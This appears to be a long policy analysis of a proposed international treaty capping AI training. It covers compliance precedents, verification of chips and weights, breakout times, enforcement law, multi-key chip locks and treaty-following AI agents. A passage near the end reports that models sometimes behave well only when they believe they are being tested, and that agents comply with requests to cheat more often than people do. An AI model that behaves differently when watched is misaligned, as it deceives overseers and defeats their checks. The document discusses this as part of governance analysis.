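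Outside funding made a difference for governments that were willing to comply but poor. It brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol, closed Russia's CFC plants and helped Albania and Russia destroy their chemical weapons. Lack of money cannot have been the decisive obstacle for the United States, the richest country involved, which was the last to finish destroying its declared chemical weapons. A payment of the usual size would not have persuaded Moscow to end the Soviet biological weapons programme, because it was already spending heavily to expand it.

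States therefore seem to meet these deadlines when they can do without what they must destroy, either because they no longer want it or because they have a substitute. Money and inspection then help them finish and trust one another. This explanation still relies partly on hindsight, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a government could do without whatever it gave up. The methyl bromide and germ weapon comparisons are more convincing because each compares cases under the same treaty.

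### Giving up something that is gaining value

Governments agreed to destroy the obsolete battleships and ageing nerve gas when these weapons were losing value. AI is becoming more valuable, and both the American and Chinese governments expect advanced AI to matter for their security. The easy cases in the table are therefore weak evidence of whether the leading states would keep a promise to cut back.

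The Soviet germ programme is a closer match. Biologists learned to splice genes in the early 1970s, just as the convention was being finished, and Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders that the new methods would make far better weapons. The convention therefore required the Soviet Union to give up a technology when it seemed most promising. Weapons work could also continue inside institutes with real civilian purposes. Both conditions could apply to AI research, although large training runs need far more equipment than a germ laboratory and are harder to hide.

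The smallpox case suggests how a government might delay destruction without cheating. The two governments that still hold the virus say they need it to develop protection against it, and each new drug or outbreak has raised another research question. A company told to delete its most capable AI model, or to stop training larger ones, could say it needed them for safety research or to defend against other people's AI. Such claims would be hard to refuse because some of them would be true.

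The chemical weapons delays are a poorer guide to an AI treaty. The US Army needed decades to destroy its stockpile, partly because nerve agents are hard to burn or neutralise safely near people's homes. Shutting down a training run takes minutes, and crushing chips is not dangerous. If a leading state missed a deadline under an AI treaty, it would probably be because it no longer wanted to comply.

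Much would then depend on substitutes, and AI has an awkward one. The replacement for a large training run is a smaller run with better methods, which would soften the loss for companies. It would also bring back the danger the cap was meant to remove, whereas the replacements for CFCs did much less damage to the ozone layer. (Some of them turned out to warm the climate strongly, and members had to add a further agreement in 2016 to reduce those.)

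A safer substitute would be income from existing models. If companies could keep selling current AI for medicine, programming and customer service, they would lose future growth under a cap but keep their present business. That may be enough for a chip maker, which can sell chips for running models as well as for training them, but probably not for a company whose investors are funding the next model. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could help smaller countries give up their own programmes in return for access, but a fund of that size, $4 billion over three decades, would not compensate the leading companies.

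Governments might also change their minds about what the technology is worth. Nixon's advisers supported giving up germ weapons partly because they feared the weapons would spread to poorer countries and leave the United States worse off. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence would escape everyone's control, they would have similar reasons to stop, and a deadline would be much easier to meet. A treaty can record that belief and help each side trust that the other holds it, but no deadline has yet made a government give up a weapon it was determined to have.

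Drafters can still make delay harder. The 1996 smallpox resolution required another vote before the virus stocks could be destroyed, which is a further reason to make cuts automatic, as in the rewritten Article VI. A few early targets, months apart, would show which states were falling behind, as the 1% target did with Russia. Members should also be able to tighten the cap quickly, without ratifying a new treaty, as they can under the Montreal Protocol.

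A treaty could also reduce the stock of AI chips by limiting their replacement, since each chip loses value with age even while computing as a whole becomes more valuable. The Washington treaty took a similar approach with ships, scheduling the replacement of each one largely by its age. Suppose that AI chips last five years and a treaty let owners replace only half of the computing power they retired, measured in H100-equivalents so that a more powerful new chip counted as more than one unit. Of every 100 units at the start, owners would retire 20 each year and add 10, leaving 50 after five years without anyone having to destroy a working chip. Five years may be too slow if the danger is close, and the schedule would not limit improvements in training methods, so it could only supplement a cap on training. But it would require the leading states to give up equipment only as it wore out,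 and these cases suggest that they are most likely to meet obligations of that kind on time.

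## What inspectors could confirm about AI

A treaty that let computing power shrink as chips wore out would work only if other governments could count the remaining chips. The same is true of anything else a leading state might promise to give up. Inspectors have to confirm what the state declares and look for what it left out. In Syria, they confirmed what the government declared but failed to find what it had left out.

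*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether an operator's declared work happened as described, whether that work followed the rules, whether known chips did any undeclared work, and whether anyone has hidden chips. Confident answers to three of these questions are of little use if inspectors cannot answer the fourth.

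### What a state could show it had given up

| What the state gives up | What inspectors could confirm | How surely | How quickly the state could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Listed chips no longer exist | Very surely for listed chips, less so for the total | As fast as it could buy or make new ones |
| Data centres | A site has closed | Surely for large sites | About four months, if it kept the chips |
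| Chip factories | A plant has stopped or changed its products | Surely | A decade or more, if the chips are gone too |
| Training runs | Declared chips are doing something else | Fairly surely with inspectors on site, poorly from a distance | Within hours |
| Model weights | One particular copy is gone | Not at all for other copies | At once, from a surviving copy |
| Research | Known researchers have moved to other work | Weakly | At once |

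A chip's destruction is easy to certify because each chip is a single object. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, officials would oversee the destruction by an approved method and record it in a certificate. If they also matched the chip's serial number to the register, they could permanently subtract it from the state's total.

The total number of chips is less certain. Inspectors would compare the register with the sales records of chip makers and distributors, but they would have many chips to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If inspectors traced 95% of two million chips, the missing 5% would be 100,000, enough for one of the world's largest data centres at the time. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a range too wide to give inspectors a reliable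 starting figure.

Large data centres are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before any cooling, and the substations and power lines that supply this are visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

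Closing a data centre proves little unless inspectors know where its chips went. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore put more trust in tracking chips from the factory than in searching for secret buildings.

Chip factories are the most promising item for a treaty because they are easy to watch and slow to replace. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most AI chips, using versions of one manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory these chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from these plants to the data centre where its owner installs it. They would need access to the inside of the plants because they could not judge a chip's abilities by watching closed trucks leave. On close examination, they could recognise AI chips by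 their large memory and their circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. The number of plants to watch will grow as China builds its own supply chain.

### Why nobody can certify that weights are gone

An inspector can watch a technician wipe or crush a drive and certify that the copy of a model on it is gone. But copying a file does not change the original, so the drive does not show how many copies someone made earlier, and the owner controls any log that recorded them. Even a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up only a terabyte, which fits on one small drive. Copies also leave no manufacturing or sales records, so inspectors have no total to check the deletions against.

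Checking where a model's weights are is easier than proving that they no longer exist. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to stop the weights from leaving a data centre, then monitoring that site closely. This could work for a future model that inspectors had followed since its training, but it is too late for models that companies have already copied between sites or published.

A treaty could also limit how people use the weights. Serving a large model to millions of customers takes many chips, which inspectors can find, but running it for a few people takes far fewer. Inspectors could therefore probably detect violations of a ban on offering a dangerous model to the public, but a requirement to delete the model would be almost impossible to enforce.

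### Checking what the chips are doing

A state that promises to stop large training runs keeps its chips, so inspectors have to show that those chips are doing permitted work. One method is compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit. The operator lists every job its chips did and how long each one took. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of those jobs on computers that both governments trust and check that the results match. They then add up the listed time and check whether the chips have enough unaccounted time for a forbidden run.

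To verify the cap in the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a site's chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days (10,000 × 24 × 30). A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 280,000 chip-hours, assuming each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. That is under 4% of the month's total, and at a site with 100,000 chips it would be under 0.4%.

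Baker and colleagues assess methods for detecting much larger violations, in which thousands of chips are used over several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would reach about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's cap. They also warn that checking chips from the outside suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly large error. Their findings therefore support a treaty with a higher cap more strongly than one with a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

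Another method limits what the chips can do. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model can answer questions with much less traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. The group could serve customers but not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to read any code. A new training method that needed less communication would weaken this approach.

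Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether an existing model is doing something dangerous, such as helping to design its successor. Scher and colleagues expect this to get harder, and perhaps become impossible, as models improve, so a treaty agreed later would be harder to verify.

### Checking that research has stopped

AI research leaves the fewest physical signs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check a ban, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher notes that some are not ready to use and that others may prove undesirable. The paper offers these methods as candidates for further study, so it gives little reason yet to think that a ban on research could be verified.

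A large secret AI project would be somewhat easier to detect because many people could report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. The officials would also check the code of permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

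One precedent for watching scientists is an international centre that, from 1994, found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons researchers, partly so that other governments would not hire them. AI research would be harder to monitor, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach, whereas a weapons laboratory needs material that inspectors can measure. Baker and colleagues add that AI may take over much of the engineering, which would leave fewer staff who could report a project.

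### How ready the methods are

The two broadest surveys give reasons for hope in the long run and caution at present. For one of them, Baker and colleagues reviewed published research and interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, chip design and international relations. Starting from the framework that IAEA inspectors use, they collected possible verification methods, looked for weaknesses in each and grouped the best into six "layers". Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance with a treaty by itself, and a treaty could use several in case one failed.

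Three of the six layers rely on equipment:

- Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do. They would give the clearest view, but today's versions are probably not secure enough, and fixing a flaw in the hardware might mean replacing it. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
- Separate devices could read a sample of the data that passes between chips. Owners could add some of them to existing equipment, but the strongest versions would require companies to redesign hardware near the chips.
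- Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs, which inspectors would compare with the declared work. This is less precise.

The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and staff interviews. Governments have long experience with all three and could begin quickly. But nobody knows how reliable these methods would be, because a whistleblower has to know about the breach and be willing to report it.

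Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that verification equipment could be defeated until engineers make substantial progress. Their study is a working paper that had not gone through formal peer review.

Scher and Thiergart reviewed earlier work and consulted experts, then made rough estimates of feasibility and development time. They considered three tasks: locating chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and showing that a tested model is the one its developer actually uses.

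For the first task, inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. One promising device is a secure processor that owners would attach to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years. They expected the vast majority of the other methods to need years of research. They were hopeful mainly because access can often replace technology. For example, an inspector in the building does not need a chip that transmits its location.

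Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft with three others, so the survey and the draft are not independent. The draft is also cautious, citing a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could resist tampering by a capable government that feared being caught. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and assumed that development would still take the full two to five years.

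Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to try out secure chip features for testing a model without exposing confidential information. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimates which country a chip is in from the time its signals take to reach Nvidia's servers. Installing the software is optional for customers, so it is more useful to an honest owner than to a foreign inspector.

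*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips without needing a processor that both governments trust. These records could provide raw evidence for compute accounting, but the method does not address hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines whether tracking and inspecting chips is technically feasible, but does not cover ordinary consumer chips or the legal and political obstacles.

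*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing verification methods first on export controls, which already exist. It gives a low effectiveness rating to one familiar check, comparing a customer's declared use of chips with its line of business. It gives a medium rating to audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide to customers, but such audits are new and fairly intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals still depend on technical tools that are not available at the standard governments would need. An AI treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on on-site inspectors.

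### How fast a state could break out

A state that keeps its chips can resume training much faster than one that has to replace them. The calculation is simple. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a less precise format that makes the chip faster. In a well-run training run it might achieve half that rate, or 10^15. Sixteen chips would then perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and reach 10^22 FLOP in about 625,000 seconds, or seven days. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes 100 times as long, about two years. (With 16-bit numbers and 40% use, it would take about five.)

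| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | When monitoring would begin in the draft's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | By the end of year 2 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |

The plan in the last column comes from an appendix to the draft and doesn't quite match the treaty text. Article V's 120-day deadline applies to every cluster above 16 H100s, while the appendix allows two years to find the smallest ones. The drafters don't expect states to meet the shorter deadline for those clusters, so it would put honest members in breach. A separate deadline for each size of cluster would be better.

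A forbidden run that lasts three hours would end before any government could respond. But crossing the cap of 10^24 FLOP once may not be very dangerous, because companies had already trained dozens of models above that size by 2025. A much larger run matters more, and it takes longer. A site with 100,000 H100s performs about 10^20 operations a second, so it would need about two months to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the cap and roughly the size that the research group Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025.

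Two months is therefore a reasonable estimate of breakout time for a state that keeps one such site, and a state with several could be faster. Inspectors who visited every few months might arrive after the run had finished. Inspectors who were always present could raise the alarm on the first day but could not stop the run themselves, and other governments would have only weeks to agree on a response.

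Reducing the number of chips lengthens breakout time only proportionally, so letting half of the computing power wear out, as in the replacement rule above, would extend it from two months to four. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP to take two years, a state could keep at most about 8,000 H100-equivalents in total, less than 1% of the H100s Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024. It is therefore hard to keep enough chips to serve the public with AI and still have a long breakout time. Drafters who let states keep the chips need permanent inspectors and a response agreed in advance.

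### What better methods do to a fixed cap

These figures assume that training methods stay the same. In 2024, Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given language model capability halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold fall each year. Their plausible range for the halving time was five to fourteen months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the fall was about fourfold a year, or a halving every six months, which is within that range.

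| Compute needed halves every | Fall in a year | What a 10^24 run could match after 3 years, by today's methods | Time until it matches a 5 × 10^26 run of today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Over 10 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Under 4 years |

A fixed cap would therefore hold back today's largest models for between four and ten years if research continued at its past speed. A halt might slow research by leaving researchers less computing power for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

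The limit on unmonitored clusters would lose its value as well. At a factor of three a year, work that takes 16 H100s today would take about five next year and less than one after three years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that monitoring these would be feasible or desirable. They rely on the treaty's ban on research to address this. Counting chips is the part of the treaty that inspectors could check best, but its value would depend in the long run on the research ban, the hardest part to check.

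Baker and colleagues, by contrast, think a limit on computing power probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely, and that verification should instead give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before the technology spreads. If they are right, a treaty meant to last for decades needs a cap that falls automatically, and even then its members should plan for when they can no longer enforce it.

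### Inspections that reveal too much

A method can work technically and still be unacceptable to the state under inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem has blocked most possible arms agreements. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help an enemy to attack. A deal is possible only if some level of openness would expose cheating without giving an enemy that help. One of their cases is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein's government feared that weapons inspectors would expose its weakness and help its enemies to overthrow it.

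A list of AI data centres and chips is fairly safe to share with inspectors. It could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Code and weights are far more sensitive because a rival who copies them gains the capability. The MIRI draft nonetheless requires inspectors to review a developer's code before they approve a training run. It forbids them to take data off site, but they could still remember a useful method.

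One possible solution is a computing centre that both governments secure. The inspecting government would provide and guard the machines so that it could trust the results, and the inspected government would control everything that left the building. Inspectors might learn only whether a training run passed or failed. Nobody has yet built such a centre for a treaty, but if one worked, governments could reach agreements that seem impossible at present under Coe and Vaynman's theory.

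Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument to dual-use technology in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, which exposes many unrelated secrets if the technology is deeply embedded. Agreement is therefore most difficult when both are true. Battleships were easy to limit because they were easy to tell apart from merchant ships. Germ research was much harder to limit, as the Soviet programme inside civilian institutes showed.

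AI in general seems to be one of the hard cases, because the same chips can serve a hospital or an army and companies use them throughout the economy. But a cap on training applies to both military and civilian work, so inspectors don't have to tell the two apart. They have to distinguish large training runs from other uses, which is easier because training needs far more communication between chips. Drafters can also encourage keeping AI chips in separate buildings, as the MIRI draft does, so that inspectors could enter without seeing a bank's records or a company's email. Military and intelligence data centres would remain the hardest sites to inspect. The draft allows less intrusive checks there, even though a government might have the strongest reasons to continue forbidden work at those sites.

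### Who can order a surprise inspection

Inspectors at declared sites cannot find undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues therefore include challenge inspections, which they say they modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they changed the most important rule.

| Rule | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Any member | Any member |
| Who can stop it | Three-quarters of a 41-member council, within 12 hours | The United States or China alone |
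| Can the inspected state vote? | No | Yes, if it is the United States or China |
| Latest time for access | 108 hours after inspectors enter the country | 24 hours after the council's decision |
| Who chooses the inspectors | The head of the OPCW | The inspected and requesting states must both approve them |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each country |

An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless at least 31 council members vote against it, whereas one under the draft goes ahead only if both the United States and China agree. If the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, it would need China's permission to send inspectors, and China would need US permission to inspect a site in the United States. The rule is strongest against smaller members, which are the least likely to build ASI.

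The two governments might not sign without this veto. Even with it, each would still have its intelligence agencies and its inspectors at declared sites, and would probably treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. But a government might also refuse in order to protect an unrelated military secret. The draft improves on the convention by making access faster, but this helps only after both governments have consented.

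Copying the convention's voting rule might not be enough either. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even though several accused others of cheating. A request is a public accusation, and a government that makes one risks a similar request in return, as well as embarrassment if inspectors find nothing.

New START avoided this by allowing each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year without having to accuse the other of anything, but only at sites the treaty listed. An AI treaty could combine the two ideas by making the draft's 20 inspections a year a right instead of a ceiling. The United States and China could then each choose 20 sites a year in the other country, declared or not, without giving a reason or asking for consent. The inspected government could cover equipment unrelated to AI, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for unrelated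 secrets, but it could not keep the inspectors out.

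## What happens when a state breaches or leaves

Inspectors can report a forbidden training run, but other governments have to stop it. They may have little time, because a site with 100,000 H100s could finish one of the largest runs in about two months. International law offers several responses, but most suit slower problems.

### What the law allows

The simplest response to a breach is to stop complying as well. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention permits this after a "material breach", meaning that a state has repudiated the treaty or violated a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one may suspend or end it. If it has more, the others may do so by unanimous agreement. A single party may also suspend its own obligations when one state's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since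 a country that keeps its promise while a rival rearms is in danger.

Suspension is slow, because a state must normally notify the other parties and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. It may also increase the danger. If China exceeded a training cap and the United States responded by suspending its own duties, both countries would be training forbidden models. A government that mainly fears falling behind might want the right to suspend, and the threat of suspension could deter a rival. But if supporters of a halt are correct that ASI would endanger everyone, retaliating in kind adds to the danger, so they need other ways to penalize the violator.

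Other states can respond to a breach by putting pressure on the violator outside the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article about AI agents, mentions two forms. Retorsion is unfriendly but lawful conduct, such as cutting diplomatic relations. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as sanctions that violate a trade agreement, but the earlier breach excuses them. They must be proportionate and aim to make the violator comply, and they may not involve force.

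After Russia suspended New START in February 2023, the United States took countermeasures. It stopped telling Russia where American missiles were and revoked Russian inspectors' visas, but it continued to observe the limits on warheads. Russia did not let American inspectors back in. The countermeasures matched the breach, but they left each government knowing less about the other's forces.

Governments can also take a breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The United States and China, the states most likely to build ASI, are both permanent members and can veto any resolution against themselves. In 2022 Russia became the first country to take a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention to the Council, asking for an investigation of laboratories in Ukraine.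 Only China voted with Russia, and the United States, Britain and France voted against.

The Council has acted against weaker states. It imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006. North Korea kept its weapons anyway, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that a veto in the UN Security Council could not block the return of sanctions. The Council lifted its sanctions, but if a government in the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could block only that vote, which would let the sanctions return. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.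 An AI treaty could likewise impose penalties automatically unless members voted to stop them. The members would have to agree on the penalties at the start, before they knew who would face them.

Trade measures can also reach countries that never joined. The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading CFCs with outsiders, and since 2000 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to trade certain chemicals only with one another. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of the MIRI proposal on the book's website, would deny outsiders AI chips and the means to make them. That could hurt a country that imports its chips, but it would do less to China, which is building its own supply chain, and little to the United States, whose companies design most AI chips.

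### Whether enforcement makes treaties work

The broadest evidence on enforcement comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022). According to the study leader's summary for Democracy Without Borders, the team spent ten years searching 11 databases, reviewing 24,096 records and identifying 224 quantitative studies of what treaties had achieved, then combined the results of the 82 stronger studies.

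Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Most treaties in other fields, including security, the environment and human rights, did not. Hoffman and colleagues found that an enforcement mechanism was the only feature within negotiators' control that might improve treaties in those fields. Treaties that succeeded seemed to work more by changing what governments saw as normal behaviour than through long legal processes.

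This is weaker evidence about an AI treaty than it first appears. A statistical study needs many countries with comparable outcomes, so it provides little evidence about an agreement between two great powers. The INF Treaty, for example, had two members and no group of similar countries to compare them with. States also choose which treaties to enforce. If they accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply, those treaties will look successful whether or not enforcement helped.

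Trade agreements are also easier to enforce. A country that loses a trade dispute may face tariffs on its exports, which hurt it and protect some of the other country's producers. No equally convenient penalty exists for building a weapon. Still, the NPT, a prominent security treaty, seems to have done better than the general finding suggests. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that its members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

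Even so, the result fits the 1996 argument by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states can keep shallow agreements without much enforcement, but that deeper ones need stronger punishments because they give each member more to gain by cheating. A cap that cut the largest training runs by a factor of ten or more would be a deep agreement. The review gives drafters a reason to use bargaining power on enforcement, but it does not show whether any penalty would restrain the United States or China.

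### Disputes and force in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues designed their enforcement articles for speed. Under Article XI, a state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the article is partly modelled, allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

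Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The website version has a fifteen-member council that decides most questions by majority, so either country could lose a vote. Majority voting would be fairer to the other members, but it would make it harder to persuade the United States and China to sign, and their signatures matter most.

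Both versions let members enforce the agreement without depending on the Council. Article XII lets any member take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that someone is trying, or is about to try, to build ASI in violation of the agreement. These actions can include sabotaging a project through cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other methods, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change a government. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and the other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows the rules.

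This puts the threat of sabotage described earlier into a treaty. Written rules have some advantages over an unwritten threat, because governments know in advance what will provoke an attack and what will end it. But they would also let China bomb an American data centre based on its own reading of the evidence, and an American president would find it very hard to keep the promise not to retaliate.

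The draft claims that force of this kind is self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. A panel advising the UN Secretary-General agreed in 2004, but said a state facing a more distant threat should take its case to the Security Council.

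Supporters can argue that "imminent" has to mean something different for ASI, because if nobody could switch such a system off, states could defend themselves only by acting before it was finished. The United States and Britain already consider whether a state will get another chance to act when they judge imminence. The argument is serious, but it requires good evidence that a particular project is about to produce ASI. The draft offers only a presumption that any unauthorised run above the limits is aimed at ASI. An outside country could fairly reply that dozens of existing models exceed the cap and threaten nobody's existence.

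The agreement would not bind a country outside it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's duties under the Charter prevail over its duties under any other treaty. The signatories cannot give one another permission to attack such a country. It is also doubtful that a signatory can consent in advance to an attack on itself that it later opposes.

The precedents cited by Scher and colleagues include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that governments do use force to stop weapons programmes, but not that doing so is lawful. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council did not condemn the 2025 strikes,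 but the United States could have vetoed any attempt to do so.

The draft could replace its claim of self-defence with a lawful alternative, a promise by parties on the Security Council to support a request to authorise force. If the United States and China led the agreement, they could make such a request against a smaller country, and it would pass if Russia, Britain and France did not veto it and enough other members voted for it. The same route would not work against the United States or China, because either could veto the request.

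### Chips that need several keys

Engineers might be able to build enforcement into the hardware. Scher and colleagues mention three ways to do this, although their draft requires none. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large clusters. They could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. Or they could equip new chips with locks that need regular approval from several governments.

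With such a lock, a secure part of the chip would check for a current licence before doing any work. Each licence would carry digital signatures from the governments that hold the keys. When the licence expired, the chip would stop until it received a new one. Governments could then enforce the treaty by not signing a new licence, which is much easier to agree on than an air strike.

The length of the licence would determine how much of a forbidden run a cheating state could complete. Suppose the run needs 60 days and the other governments refuse to sign new licences from the first day. The chips could complete at most half the run with a 30-day licence, and about 12% with a seven-day licence. Shorter licences limit cheating more, but a lost connection or a disagreement between officials could then shut down ordinary services within a week.

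If every chip needed both an American and a Chinese signature, either government could shut down the other's hospitals and banks by withholding its signature during an unrelated quarrel. A neutral agency could hold a third key, with any two signatures enough to keep a chip running. Neither government could then stop the other's chips unless the agency agreed. But the agency would in effect decide every dispute between them, and neither has ever given an international body that much power over its economy.

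The locks would also have to resist the governments that own the chips. No current chip is secure enough, millions of existing ones have no lock, and a country with its own factories could make chips without one. Finke hopes such hardware will exist but plans for an agreement without it.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another proposal, *Treaty-Following AI*, concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent working for a government would follow its instructions but refuse any that would violate a particular treaty. The treaty's text would be a fixed limit on the agent's actions, similar to the written principles that companies already train models to follow.

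Before acting, the agent would look for any treaty provision that its goal or plan might violate. It would then consider the plausible readings of that provision and, if the text was unclear, consult other rules or the decisions of a tribunal named in the treaty. Finally, it would estimate the chance that the action would breach the treaty. If that chance exceeded a level the treaty's members had accepted, the agent would refuse and could suggest another way to proceed. To save computing power, it might reserve this full analysis for doubtful cases.

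According to the article, ordinary AI agents will make treaties harder to keep. A soldier or official who receives an illegal order may refuse it, leak it or worry about prosecution, but an agent that cares only about its government's wishes will do none of these. In experiments the article cites, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Other governments would also find it hard to tell whether an agent broke a treaty under orders or on its own initiative.

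Current models can do some of the legal work. In one experiment, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a contest in which law students argue an imaginary case before an international court. The entries received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, but the judges thought their legal analysis was weak. In another test, by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how lawyers identify customary law, but further questioning showed that they had not used that method to reach their own answers. Inspectors therefore could not rely on an agent's written reasoning to explain its decision.

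The larger problem for an AI treaty is that each government controls its own agents. A government could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and secretly use a different one, so other countries would still have to verify what was running on its chips. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges this difficulty, and also acknowledges that models sometimes behave well only while they think someone is testing them. Treaty-following agents are an especially poor fit for a halt on ASI, because the case for a halt is that nobody can reliably make advanced AI follow instructions. They could be more useful for narrower promises, such as a ban on cyberattacks against power grids, where a government wants to comply but fears that its own agents might not.

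### How states have left

A state that no longer wants to comply can also leave openly. The table compares four treaties that members left with one that expired.

| Treaty | What happened | Notice required | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | The United States left in June 2002 | Six months | The danger of missile attacks by terrorists or hostile smaller states |
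| NPT | North Korea announced its exit in January 2003 | Three months | American hostility and a resolution by the IAEA |
| INF Treaty | The United States left in August 2019 | Six months | Russia's banned missile |
| New START | Russia suspended it in February 2023, and it expired in February 2026 | Three months to withdraw; no provision for suspension | Alleged American violations |
| Landmine ban | Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland early in 2026 | Six months | The military threat from Russia |

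(The appendix to Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty says three.)

Most of these treaties have the same "extraordinary events" clause as the NPT. It requires a leaving state to explain its reasons, but the state decides for itself whether they are sufficient, so the requirement has never prevented an exit. The United States left the INF Treaty because of another member's breach, but it left the ABM Treaty because of countries outside it. The five European states left the landmine ban because of Russia, which had never joined. Drafters of an AI treaty should therefore expect that it could lose members if an outside country began to catch up.

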